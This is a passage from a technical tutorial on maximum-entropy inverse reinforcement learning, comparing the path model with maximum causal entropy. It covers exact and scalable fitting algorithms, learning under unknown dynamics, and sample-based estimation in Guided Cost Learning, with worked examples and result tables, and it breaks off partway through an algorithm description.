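The path model differs only in that it replaces Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') with log Σ P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s')). Exponentiating before averaging gives more weight to better outcomes, so for the same V this quantity is never smaller than the plain average, and the gap grows as the values of the possible next states spread further apart. In the gamble it is 1.32 instead of 0. When each action has only one possible next state, the two expressions are equal, so the models are the same.

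Ziebart and colleagues also prove that the worst-case guarantee on log loss carries over to this setting, where a predictor sees each state only as it occurs. The path model has no such guarantee. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), extends the principle to multiplayer games and applies it to taxi routes and to people walking indoors.

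### The fitting loop

The procedure has the same structure as the one for road maps and, with a linear reward, also avoids poor local maxima. It starts with any weights θ and repeats three steps until the weights converge.

1. **Soft value iteration.** Compute Q, V and π for the current reward, working backward from the last time step. If there is no last step, repeat the equations until V stops changing, which it always does when γ is below 1. This step needs P(s'|s,a), to average V over next states.
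2. **Forward visit counts.** Move the starting probabilities forward as on the road map, but divide each action's share among its possible next states according to P(s'|s,a). Adding up over time, with a factor γᵗ at step t, gives the visit frequencies D(s,a). This step needs the dynamics too.
3. **Gradient step.** Move θ along μ_E − Σ D(s,a) φ(s,a). This step needs no dynamics.

A neural network can replace the linear reward, with the network's gradient taking the place of φ(s,a). Gleave and Toyer say this works well in practice, though the feature-matching justification no longer holds.

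Luck can still distort the fit when the dataset is small. If the payoff is the only feature in the gamble with payoffs of ±2, a demonstrator who gambles ten times and wins seven has an average payoff of 0.8, but every policy has an expected payoff of 0. The gradient is therefore 0.8 for every θ, and the weight grows without limit. The derivation in Gleave and Toyer assumes that the demonstrated outcomes occur as often as the dynamics predict, which they call a reasonable approximation for a large enough dataset. With few demonstrations, it is safer to maximize the log-probability of the recorded actions, because that depends on each action's expected outcome rather than the one that happened to follow.

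### Experiments with random outcomes

Ziebart and colleagues compared maximum causal entropy with the path model on a pursuit game. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each agent's moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 1. Each agent also liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. The models learned from five trajectories of 40 steps and predicted the actions in a sixth. Across six versions of the game, maximum causal entropy consistently predicted the actions better. This is the paper's most direct comparison of the two models. It supports the claim about imitation but does not test the learned reward, because it measures only prediction.

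Their helicopter experiment did include a retraining test of the reward. The researchers added noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering in a simulator with random disturbances, and recorded five flights of 100 steps. They then learned a reward from these imperfect flights, computed the best controller for it, and scored that controller by the true reward. The new controller always did at least as well as the noisy demonstrations and often did better. Maximum margin planning did poorly, because no reward of the assumed form made the noisy flights optimal. The task partly explains the success. Hovering has a quadratic reward, for which the researchers say this performance is guaranteed, and they ran the test under the original dynamics.

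### Keeping the path model and computing it exactly

Snoswell and colleagues instead defended the original formula. Let q(τ) be the product of the starting probability and the transition probabilities along τ, leaving out the probabilities of the agent's choices. They look for the distribution p that matches the feature expectations and minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q, Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)). The derivation for road maps still works with log(p(τ)/q(τ)) in place of log p(τ), so p(τ) is proportional to q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)), which is exactly the path model. This derivation doesn't assume that Z is constant or that randomness has little effect. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same formula, but includes a baseline policy in q.

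A sound derivation doesn't remove the bias, though, because p may be any distribution over trajectories, including one in which the agent wins 98% of its coin tosses. Snoswell and colleagues suggest reading p as a policy that can change over time, but no policy of any kind achieves that. If p has to come from a real policy, the transition probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel:

Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)) = E[Σ log π(a|s)]

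The right-hand side is the negative of the causal entropy, so the two methods minimize the same quantity. They differ only in whether p must be a distribution an agent could produce. Ziebart and colleagues had nearly derived the causal recursion in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* by maximizing entropy relative to the uncontrolled dynamics. Their printed formula has Z(s') in the exponent where it should have log Z(s'), so copying it into code would introduce an error.

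Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithm printed in 2008 gives only approximate visit frequencies. This is because its backward pass uses the path model, but its forward pass uses the real dynamics. In the ±2 gamble, the forward pass gives the agent a 39.5% chance of winning (a 0.79 chance of gambling times a 0.5 chance that the gamble pays off), while the path model gives 78%.

Their exact algorithm combines forward and backward totals, as *Navigate Like a Cabbie* did, but weights each transition by its probability and keeps separate totals for each time step. Normally, each trajectory length would need its own backward pass, so the running time would grow with the square of the longest length, L. The researchers instead pad shorter trajectories to length L with a dummy state that has zero reward. A single backward pass is then enough, and the running time grows linearly with L.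 Padding made the program about 10 times faster on a 4×4 grid and about 100 times faster on an 8×8 one.

The accuracy test used FrozenLake, a standard 16-square task in which the agent slips on ice. The experiment used 50 demonstrations from an optimal policy and was repeated 50 times. Error is the shortfall in a retraining test, summed over all starting states.

| Algorithm | Retraining error | Log-likelihood of the demonstrations |
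|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 | −133 |
| As printed in 2008 | 634.0 | −336 |
| As revised in 2010 | 596.7 | −365 |

The exact algorithm cut the error by more than a factor of ten. The 2010 revision in the last row is a corrected manuscript of the 2008 paper. It is easily confused with maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues also published in 2010. Snoswell and colleagues did not test maximum causal entropy, so their result is good evidence for exact computation within the path model but not evidence about which of the two models is better.

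The remaining error of 55.2 fell to zero when Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed episodes from the demonstrations. Even the optimal policy on FrozenLake reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes, because the agent can slip on the ice. The path model assumes that the agent can largely choose its outcomes, and a dataset with only successes fits that assumption. With the failures left in, the model probably treats some slips as preferences.

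An example shows how large that mistake can be. If the gamble instead pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, its expected payoff is +1, while the safe option still pays 0. A soft-optimal demonstrator with a weight of 1 on the payoff then gambles 73% of the time and earns 0.73 on average. With unlimited data, three ways of fitting the weight give these results.

| Method | Learned weight | Predicted share of gambles |
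|---|---|---|
| Path model, exact visit frequencies | 0.10 | 53% |
| Path model's action probabilities, real dynamics in the forward pass | 0.53 | 73% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1.00 | 73% |

The exact path model treats the demonstrator as if it could influence the outcomes of its gambles. Such an agent would lose less often if it cared about the payoff, so the demonstrator's losses in half its gambles lead to a very small fitted weight. The model matches the demonstrator's average of 0.73 only by making wins more likely than they are, and its action probabilities would average 0.53 in the real environment. The second method, the combination used in the 2008 algorithm, imitates the demonstrator correctly but with about half the true weight. All three weights would pass a retraining test here because any positive weight makes gambling the best action. With several features, however, the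 distortion could differ between features and change which action is best.

### Which formulation to use

If each action has one known result, the path model and maximum causal entropy give the same answer, and the path formula is simpler. If outcomes are random and the demonstrator couldn't foresee them, maximum causal entropy is the right default, as Gleave and Toyer also recommend. It needs the same table of transition probabilities as the path model.

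The exact algorithm of Snoswell and colleagues is the right choice for anyone with a reason to keep the path model, such as demonstrations that contain only successes. Sometimes an outcome looks random to the researcher, but the demonstrator can predict it. For example, a taxi driver who has heard the traffic report knows which bridge is blocked. In that case, it is better to add the report to the state.

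An easy way to check the size of the bias in a fitted path model is to compare how often each next state follows each action in the model with the true transition probability, P(s'|s,a). If the two are close, the bias is small. In the ±2 gamble, a win follows the risky action 98% of the time in the model, but the true probability is 50%.

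## When the exact calculation can be kept and when it cannot

The exact fit relies on four things:

- known transition probabilities, P(s'|s,a)
- a state space small enough to sweep, so that the program can update every state in each pass
- a planner that runs again after every change to the reward
- features that a person has chosen.

A project can lack only one of these four. A warehouse robot may have a perfect floor plan but no good features, while a hospital may have a short list of patient states but little knowledge of how treatments change them. Each gap has its own remedy, which leaves most of the exact calculation unchanged.

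### Learning the features

Hand-chosen features fail when the true reward depends on a feature nobody listed, or on a combination of the listed ones. The best single weight for the three routes to the hospital brought the gradient to zero, but the model still predicted the wrong share of trips on individual roads. The predicted share was 24% for the smoother road from the junction, compared with 20% in the recordings.

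Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make use of these leftover errors. They replace the weighted sum θ·φ(s,a) with a neural network that takes the features as input and outputs a reward. The chain rule then splits the gradient into two factors:

∇L = Σ (D_E(s,a) − D(s,a)) · ∇r(s,a)

D_E(s,a) is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and D(s,a) is how often the model does. The error signal is D_E − D, which is positive where the demonstrator takes an action more often than the model, so the reward there should rise. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight in a network affects its output, uses this signal to compute the gradient for every weight. With a linear reward, ∇r is φ(s,a), and the formula reduces to the earlier gradient.

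On the hospital map, a network could give a reward of −1.25 to each road with one rough segment and −1.95 to the road with two. The three routes would then have their recorded shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, which no single weight could produce.

The planner and the forward visit counts are unchanged and still use the transition probabilities. The gradient is still exact, but L can now have several peaks, so the search may end at a poor one.

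Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on artificial grids, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. They scored each learned reward with a retraining test and repeated the test on new random maps. In Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects, a cell is good if it is within three steps of one colour and two steps of another, and bad if it is only near the first. The linear method could not capture this rule. The network matched the best earlier method, which used Gaussian processes (a flexible way of fitting smooth curves), but needed more demonstrations.

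Binaryworld is harder because a single cell's colour has little bearing on the reward by itself. Every cell is red or blue, and the reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a 3-by-3 block are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The network clearly beat the Gaussian-process method, which gave inaccurate rewards for colour patterns it had not seen.

In both tests, the network still received well-chosen inputs, such as distances to objects. In a final test, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave it only the raw map and added convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring cells. With enough extra demonstrations, its performance approached that of the version with designed features. This works for grids, where "neighbouring" has an obvious meaning, but someone still has to decide what goes on the map.

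### What a sweep costs

Snoswell and colleagues give the running time of their exact algorithm as O(|S|²|A|L), where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and L the length of the longest trajectory. The number of states is squared because, in the worst case, any state can lead to any other.

Real road networks need far less computation than the worst-case bound. The Porto network has 292,604 states and 594,933 turns, and the longest trips in the study had 400 states. For these sizes, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per pass, but each turn leads to just one road segment, so a pass needs only about 240 million. Training took around eight hours on a 24-core workstation.

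The exact calculation is impractical for a robot arm with seven joints. The arm's state consists of seven angles and seven velocities, and dividing each of these 14 numbers into 10 bins gives 10¹⁴ states. Suppose a movement lasts 100 steps, and at each step every motor can push forward, push backward or do nothing. The arm then has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions per step.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
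| Worst-case operations per pass | 2 × 10³³ |
| Operations if each action has one outcome | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time for the latter at a trillion operations per second | about 250 days |
| Memory for one table of V, at 8 bytes per state | 800 terabytes |

That is the time for a single reward update, and fitting a reward takes many. The grid is also too coarse to be useful, since a joint that turns full circle gets bins 36 degrees wide. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁴, or 16,384. A faster computer can't offset this growth, so a large problem is feasible only if it has structure to exploit.

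### Two hundred million states on Google Maps

A road network does have such structure, because each segment connects to only a few others. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a fit on 200 million states, using two weeks of trips split between training and evaluation. The researchers kept the known map and the repeated planning, and reduced the computation in four ways.

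1. **Splitting the world into regions.** Each region has its own reward model, and the models train in parallel. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the calculation has to consider every reasonable route for a trip.
2. **Compressing the map.** The program merges a segment that has only one exit into the next segment, and splits junctions with unusually many exits so that the tables contain less padding. Together these made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy.
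3. **Starting closer to the answer.** Instead of setting Z to 0 everywhere except the destination, the researchers start the backward pass from the exponentiated reward of the best route from each state, which an ordinary route planner finds quickly. This is never more than the true Z, which also counts all the other routes. Training became 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.
4. **Limiting the horizon.** The model considers all routes for the first H steps and only the best route after that. With H = 10, training was 70% faster than with the full maximum-entropy calculation.

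The fourth change alters the model as well as the speed. An unlimited horizon gives the maximum-entropy model, while a horizon of H = 1 gives the best-route action model that Ziebart and colleagues criticised for label bias. The Google researchers compared all three in nine cities, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole recorded route.

| Model | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
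| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Best-route action model, large reward | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy, large reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Limited horizon, large reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The "large reward" combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every connection between road segments. It accounts for most of the gain, about five percentage points over a linear reward. The last three models differ by less than one point, and for two-wheelers the best-route action model did better than maximum entropy. Label bias, which seemed to matter in Pittsburgh, did little harm to route accuracy here. The limited-horizon method leads the runner-up by about 0.2 points in each column, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.051 and 0.122).

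The worldwide driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train and raised exact matches from 42.8% with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, which is the headline relative gain of 16%. The other headline figure, a 24% relative gain over the hand-tuned penalties, is for two-wheelers, for which the researchers had no worldwide data.

These results are about imitation. Many of the adjustments to individual roads correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, and fitting produced a large positive adjustment for that road. This correction helps with any trip through that part of Nottingham but does not apply in other cities. Accuracy fell when the researchers tested regional models outside their own regions.

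They also ran into the infinite sums that loops can cause, which showed up as sudden spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero. Their proofs supply a safeguard that takes little computation. Z is finite if the exponentiated rewards of the roads leaving each state always add up to less than 1.

### Avoiding the repeated planner

Sometimes the tables fit in memory, but running the planner after every reward update takes too long. Better starting values and a shorter horizon shorten each run. In 2010, Dvijotham and Todorov avoided the runs altogether by learning the value function V instead of the reward.

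The idea is easiest to see when each action has one known result and the reward depends only on the state. The soft Bellman equations, without discounting, then become

V(s) = r(s) + log Σ exp(V(s'))
π(a|s) = exp(V(s')) / Σ exp(V(s'))

where the sums run over the states that the available actions lead to. The reward has dropped out of the second line, so one can fit V directly to the recorded actions without any planning. Rearranging the first line then gives the reward, r(s) = V(s) − log Σ exp(V(s')).

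The drawback is that V needs its own features. A road's surface is an obvious feature for a reward, but the value of standing on that road depends on everything between it and the destination. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, say that good features for V are hard to construct and do not carry over to other tasks. In their tests, the method generalised poorly to states the demonstrations had not covered.

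### Smooth movements with known physics

Levine and Koltun's own method avoids both the sweep and the planner. It applies to continuous movements with known, deterministic dynamics, such as those of an arm in a physics simulator. Given the starting state, the list of actions u determines the whole trajectory, so the total reward is a function r(u). The maximum-entropy model gives u a probability density of exp(r(u))/Z, where Z is now an integral over all possible lists of actions.

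That integral is usually impossible to compute. Levine and Koltun therefore approximate r near each demonstration by a quadratic function, which turns exp(r) into a bell curve with a known integral. This is the **Laplace approximation**. Let g be the gradient of r at the demonstrated actions, H the matrix of second derivatives and d the length of u. The approximate log-probability of the demonstration is

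½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term is zero if the demonstration lies exactly at a peak of the reward and negative otherwise. The second term is larger when the peak is steeper. The best reward therefore has steep peaks close to the demonstrations.

Take a single action whose ideal value is 1, with reward r(u) = −k(u − 1)²/2 and an unknown k. Here g = −k(u − 1) and H = −k, so the formula becomes

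−½k(u − 1)² + ½ log k − ½ log 2π

The average of this over the demonstrations is highest when k equals 1 divided by the mean squared error. A demonstrator who typically misses by 0.1 gets k = 100, and one who misses by 0.2 gets k = 25. The result is exact in this example because the reward is quadratic.

For the seven-joint arm, 100 steps with seven motors give 700 actions, so H is a 700-by-700 matrix. Solving the equations takes on the order of 700³, or about 340 million, operations per demonstration, compared with 2 × 10¹⁹ for a sweep of the grid. A further approximation, which treats the dynamics as linear around the demonstration, makes the number of operations proportional to the length of the movement.

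Levine and Koltun tested this on a simulated flat arm with a growing number of links. The gridded maximum-entropy method became intractable beyond two links, or four state dimensions. The Laplace method kept working as they added links, and its rewards did not get noticeably worse in a retraining test from new starting positions. They also learned three driving styles in a simulator, using sixteen 13-second human examples of each. The "aggressive" policy averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human. The "tailgater" policy matched the human less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3.

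Because the Laplace method uses only trajectories near the demonstrations, it can learn from a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route, without having to account for the choice of route. In a navigation task with such examples, it recovered a good reward, while the gridded method did not, however many examples it had. But if the driver did choose the route carefully, the Laplace method does not use that information.

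The method also needs features that change smoothly, which rules out a penalty that switches on at the edge of a lane. It assumes that each action has one known outcome and that the task has a fixed length. *Diversity in Action* (Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2020) extended it to two interacting agents, each of which faces random outcomes because the other's choices are unpredictable.

### Unknown dynamics

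If the learner can act in the environment, the simplest remedy is to try each action many times, count the outcomes and use the resulting table in the exact fit. Often the learner can't do this and has only the recorded demonstrations, which are a poor basis for a transition model. A skilled demonstrator rarely takes bad actions or enters bad states, so there is little or no data on what happens there, but planning requires those probabilities to explain why the demonstrator avoided them.

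Errors in the model directly affect the learned reward. In the earlier choice between a safe 0 and a gamble on +3 or −1, the demonstrator has a weight of 1 on the payoff and gambles 73% of the time. A learner that has the wrong odds and fits the weight by maximising the log-probability of the recorded actions gets the following weights:

| Believed chance of winning | Believed average payoff | Fitted weight |
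|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% (correct) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 20% | −0.2 | −5.0 |

Each row reproduces the 73% exactly. In the last row, though, the learner infers that the demonstrator dislikes money, and an agent trained on that reward with the true odds would almost never gamble. Near the break-even point, a tiny error in the believed chance can flip the sign of the weight, which is 25 at a believed chance of 26% and −25 at 24%.

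Theoretical work supports this worry. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for nearly all standard models of behaviour, a wrong transition function removes the guarantee that the learned reward has the right optimal policies. It adds that a small error will presumably lead to similar policies. However, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how differently two rewards rank policies and find that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward.

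Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bound the damage to the learned policy. If the true reward never exceeds R in size, the loss in expected return is at most

γR/(1−γ)² · d

where d is the largest error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, added up over the next states. With γ = 0.99, keeping the loss within a tenth of the largest possible return requires d to be about 0.001 or less. With γ = 0.9, about 0.011 is enough. This is a worst case, and many models will do better, but it shows how quickly the required accuracy rises when distant rewards matter.

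Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate the transition probabilities and the reward together. They maximise

Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log P(s'|s,a)

over all recorded steps. The second sum is the usual fit to observed outcomes. The first also depends on the dynamics, because the demonstrator's policy reflects what the demonstrator expects each action to do. If a hiker with a hurried stride keeps walking around a forest, that is evidence that the forest is slow going, even if no recording shows anyone entering it.

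Each round of the algorithm runs soft value iteration with the current reward and dynamics, computes the derivative of Q with respect to each reward and dynamics parameter, and updates all the parameters together by gradient ascent. One pass of the derivative computation takes on the order of N(|S||A|)² operations for N parameters. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 47 parameters, that is over a billion operations, so this method is practical only for small state spaces.

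Herman and colleagues tested joint estimation of the reward and dynamics on a grid made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest, and the program had to learn 45 transition parameters and two reward weights. Joint estimation gave more accurate dynamics and a policy closer to the demonstrator's than estimating the dynamics first and then fitting a maximum causal entropy reward, especially with few demonstrations. When the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second image, the joint method again predicted behaviour best.

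But the hiker might simply dislike trees. In the gamble, any weight and believed payoff whose product is 1 explain the choices equally well, and only observed outcomes can distinguish between them. This was easier in the satellite experiment because all forest cells shared the same dynamics, so a few crossings revealed the odds for all of them, and because Herman and colleagues assumed the demonstrator knew the true odds. Without such assumptions, joint estimation can imitate the demonstrator well and still confuse a dislike of forest with the risk of crossing it.

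### Choosing a method

| Situation | Remedy | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| All four requirements hold | Exact fit | – |
| No adequate features | Reward network | Dynamics, sweep, repeated planner |
| Many states, few connections each | Regions, compression, shorter horizon | Known map, repeated planner, much computing |
| Planner too slow | Learn V, then derive the reward | Dynamics, good features for V |
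| Continuous states, known smooth dynamics | Laplace approximation | Deterministic outcomes, smooth features |
| Unknown dynamics, few states, environment accessible | Try the actions and count outcomes | Sweep, repeated planner, features |
| Unknown dynamics, few states, recordings only | Joint estimation | Sweep, repeated planner, features, shared structure in the dynamics |
| Unknown dynamics, large or continuous state space | Estimate Z from sampled trajectories | A simulator or the real system to sample from |

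## Guided Cost Learning and the use of sampled behaviour

For a robot arm sliding a plate into a rack, Z cannot be computed exactly because there are too many states to sweep and no model of the contact between the plate and the rack. Sample-based methods instead estimate Z from a limited number of trajectories that a policy has carried out. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) made this work on a real robot with a neural reward by training the sampling policy alongside the reward.

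### Estimating Z from samples

Let q(τ) be the probability that the sampler, a policy used to generate trajectories, produces τ. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by q(τ) turns the sum into an average:

Z = Σ exp(r(τ)) = Σ q(τ) · exp(r(τ))/q(τ) = E_q[exp(r(τ))/q(τ)]

The average over M sampled trajectories therefore estimates Z. The ratio w = exp(r(τ))/q(τ) is the **importance weight**. If the sampler produces one trajectory twice as often as another with the same reward, each sample of the first counts half as much. The sampler must be able to produce every trajectory, because the estimate omits any that it cannot produce. In continuous spaces the sum becomes an integral and q becomes a density, but the formula for the estimate stays the same.

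With N demonstrations τᵢ and M samples τⱼ, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is approximately

L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ r(τᵢ) − log (1/M) Σ wⱼ

The derivative of wⱼ is wⱼ · ∇r(τⱼ), so the gradient is

∇L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇r(τᵢ) − Σ wⱼ ∇r(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

This is the earlier gradient with a weighted average of samples in place of the model's exact expectation. Backpropagation through a reward network weights each demonstration by 1/N and each sample by −wⱼ/Σw. The amount of computation depends on the number and length of the trajectories, and the method needs no table of states.

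### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The weight seems to require the dynamics, since q(τ) is the probability of a whole trajectory, including its random outcomes. Write T(τ) for the product of the starting probability and all the transition probabilities along τ. The path model of 2008 scores a trajectory by T(τ) · exp(r(τ)), and the sampler produces it with probability T(τ) · Π π(a|s). The same factor T(τ) appears in both, so

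Z = E_q[T(τ) exp(r(τ)) / (T(τ) Π π(a|s))] = E_q[exp(r(τ)) / Π π(a|s)]

The transition probabilities cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the sampler's own actions, which the learner knows because it chose them. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) used this cancellation to fit a reward without a transition model.

The transition probabilities still affect the result, because they determine which trajectories the sampler produces. The learner no longer has to know them, but it must collect trajectories in the real environment or a simulator, so a hospital with only past patient records cannot use the method in this form.

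Sampling also doesn't remove the path model's bias towards risk. In the earlier gamble, the safe action has a payoff of 0 and the risky one has a payoff of +2 or −2. If the sampler chooses each action half the time, a quarter of its trajectories are wins, each with a weight of 7.39/0.5. After weighting, wins make up 78% of the total, the same impossible figure that the path model gave. The printed formulas of Guided Cost Learning avoid this bias by assuming that each action has one outcome, as Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) point out in a footnote to *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*.

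The bias can be avoided if the sampler is already soft-optimal for the current reward, because the unweighted average of its feature counts is then the model's term in the maximum causal entropy gradient. But this requires fully training a policy after every reward update, which is the computation that sampling was meant to avoid.

### When the sampler misses the best route

The three routes to the hospital show how inaccurate the estimate can be. At the fitted weight, their exponentiated rewards are 0.3465, 0.1201 and 0.0416, and Z is 0.51. Suppose the sampler takes route 1, the best, on only 2% of trips and the other two on 49% each. A trip on route 1 has a weight of 0.3465/0.02 = 17.3, while trips on the other two have weights of 0.25 and 0.08.

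Twenty samples give the following estimates, if the trips that avoid route 1 divide evenly between the other two.

| Trips on route 1 | Probability | Estimate of Z | Estimated rough segments | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.16 | 2.26 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.02 | 1.19 | +0.21 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.88 | 1.10 | +0.30 |
| True values | – | 0.51 | 1.40 | 0 |

The estimate of Z is right on average, but no single set of twenty samples gives a value close to Z. Two times out of three the estimate is much too low, which makes the demonstrations look more probable than they are.

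A common check on importance weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is low when a few samples dominate. If one of the twenty sampled trips takes route 1, the effective sample size is 1.4, a clear warning. If none does, it is 16 because the remaining weights are similar in size, so the check is most reassuring when the sample has missed the best route.

Further training on such a sample makes the problem worse. If the sample contains only routes 2 and 3, lowering θ reduces the estimate of Z faster than it reduces the reward of the demonstrations, which average 1.4 rough segments. The estimated likelihood then rises without limit as θ falls. Finn and colleagues found that when the batches of samples were small, their objective frequently became unbounded unless they added demonstrations to the samples.

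The weights are inconvenient, and some researchers have suggested leaving them out, so that each sample counts in proportion to exp(r(τ)) alone. With the 2% sampler, the expected number of rough segments at the fitted θ would then be 2.16 instead of the correct 1.40. Gradient ascent would keep lowering θ until it reached −3.67, and a driver with that θ would take route 1 on 97% of trips.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the sampler already drives well and takes route 1 on 90% of trips and the others on 5% each. Without the weights, the fitted θ is +0.66, which would mean the driver likes rough roads. The estimate is positive because the demonstrator uses rough roads more than this sampler does, and an unweighted fit reflects only that difference.

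The best sampler chooses the three routes with the model's probabilities of 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. Every weight (0.3465/0.68, 0.1201/0.24 and 0.0416/0.08) then equals Z, or 0.51 up to rounding, so a single sample gives the exact answer. In general, the best q(τ) is proportional to exp(r(τ)), but constructing this sampler requires already knowing the reward and having a soft-optimal policy for it.

A good match matters more for long trajectories because the importance weight is a product over time steps. If the sampler's probabilities are off by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the weight is off by a factor of almost 14,000.

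### Samplers chosen in advance

The first sample-based methods used a fixed sampler. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds the trajectory distribution that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the distribution under a baseline policy. Boularias and colleagues allow each feature a small mismatch ε, based on how much a limited sample can vary by chance. This tolerance adds a term to the gradient that pulls every weight towards zero with constant strength.

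The samples can come from any policy, and Boularias and colleagues used a uniformly random one in two of their three experiments. When all trajectories have the same length and the baseline policy is uniform, the method fits the same model as the path version of maximum entropy. Snoswell and colleagues use this connection to derive a sampled version of the path model, but warn that it may be biased when trajectories differ in length.

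Boularias and colleagues compared relative entropy with a method that first estimated the transition probabilities and then fitted a maximum-entropy reward. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, ten demonstrations were enough for near-optimal driving with either method. The second method had an advantage there, because its program received a list of the possible next states and had to learn only the chances of success. On a 50-by-50 grid with random starting positions, the estimated model was inaccurate, and the reward fitted to it missed the goal entirely. Relative entropy recovered a reward close to the true one from ten sampled trajectories.

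Their third task was ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human attempts and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. To test the learned reward, they started a policy search from slightly altered versions of the other seven, none of which caught the ball directly. With 1,000 sampled trajectories for learning the reward, the resulting policy caught the ball every time. The test therefore retrained a policy on the learned reward and used catching the ball as a stand-in for the unknown true reward. There were 290 features, made up of 29 measurements in each of ten time windows. One of the measurements was whether the ball was in the cup, which made the test easier.

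Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, sampled near the demonstrations instead. Their path integral method requires only that a demonstration be better than similar movements, so it does not need to consider entirely different ways of doing the task. They used it to learn how a robot arm should choose among the many postures that put its hand in the same place, and to learn a reward for planning grasping movements. The method also selects features, because a penalty on the absolute values of the feature weights sets many of them to zero.

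Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, describe the procedure in detail. They applied it to people reaching for parts while working next to a partner. Their model of the body had 23 degrees of freedom, and one reach had 100 points in time, so each trajectory was a list of 2,300 numbers. Around each demonstration they drew smooth random variations from a fixed Gaussian distribution, and discarded those that collided with the partner or the surroundings. They then chose the weights that maximise

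Σ log [exp(θ·f(τᵢ)) / Σ exp(θ·f(τᵢₛ))]

where τᵢₛ are the variations on demonstration τᵢ. The problem has no poor local maxima. It also has no importance weights, so the fitted θ depends on how widely the variations spread.

The learned reward predicted new reaching movements better than hand-tuned rewards in most cases. Mainprice and colleagues caution that the fitted weights are not informative about human movement if the features leave out what people really care about. They aimed only to build a model that predicts well.

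Both kinds of fixed sampler produce too few of some trajectories that the estimate needs. Random actions hardly ever produce a skilled movement on a seven-joint arm, so the estimate misses the trajectories that matter most. Samples near the demonstrations include few bad trajectories, so the reward can be wrong everywhere else without affecting the fit. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that path integral methods scale well but are sensitive to the choice of samples.

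Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) had already tried a partial remedy in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*. They started with 50 variations on a single demonstration, then repeatedly fitted the weights, computed the best trajectory under the new reward and added it to the set. Each added trajectory shows where the current reward is too high. They tested this only on a simulated point moving in a plane and called the results preliminary.

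### Training the sampler along with the reward

Guided Cost Learning improves the sampler a little after every reward update, so that it moves towards the ideal q. Minimising the KL divergence between q and the model's distribution p(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z gives the objective. By definition,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(τ)] − E_q[r(τ)] + log Z

and log Z does not depend on q. The sampler should therefore maximise E_q[r(τ)] + H(q), its expected reward plus its entropy. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, and its solution is exactly the sampler with equal weights.

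The algorithm runs as follows.

1. **Start the sampler.** Use either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations, which roughly follows their average.
2. **Collect trajectories.** Run the current sampler on the robot or in the simulator. Finn and colleagues ran it five times per round in simulation.
3. **Pool the samples.** Add the new trajectories to all those from earlier rounds, because robot time is too valuable to throw any away.
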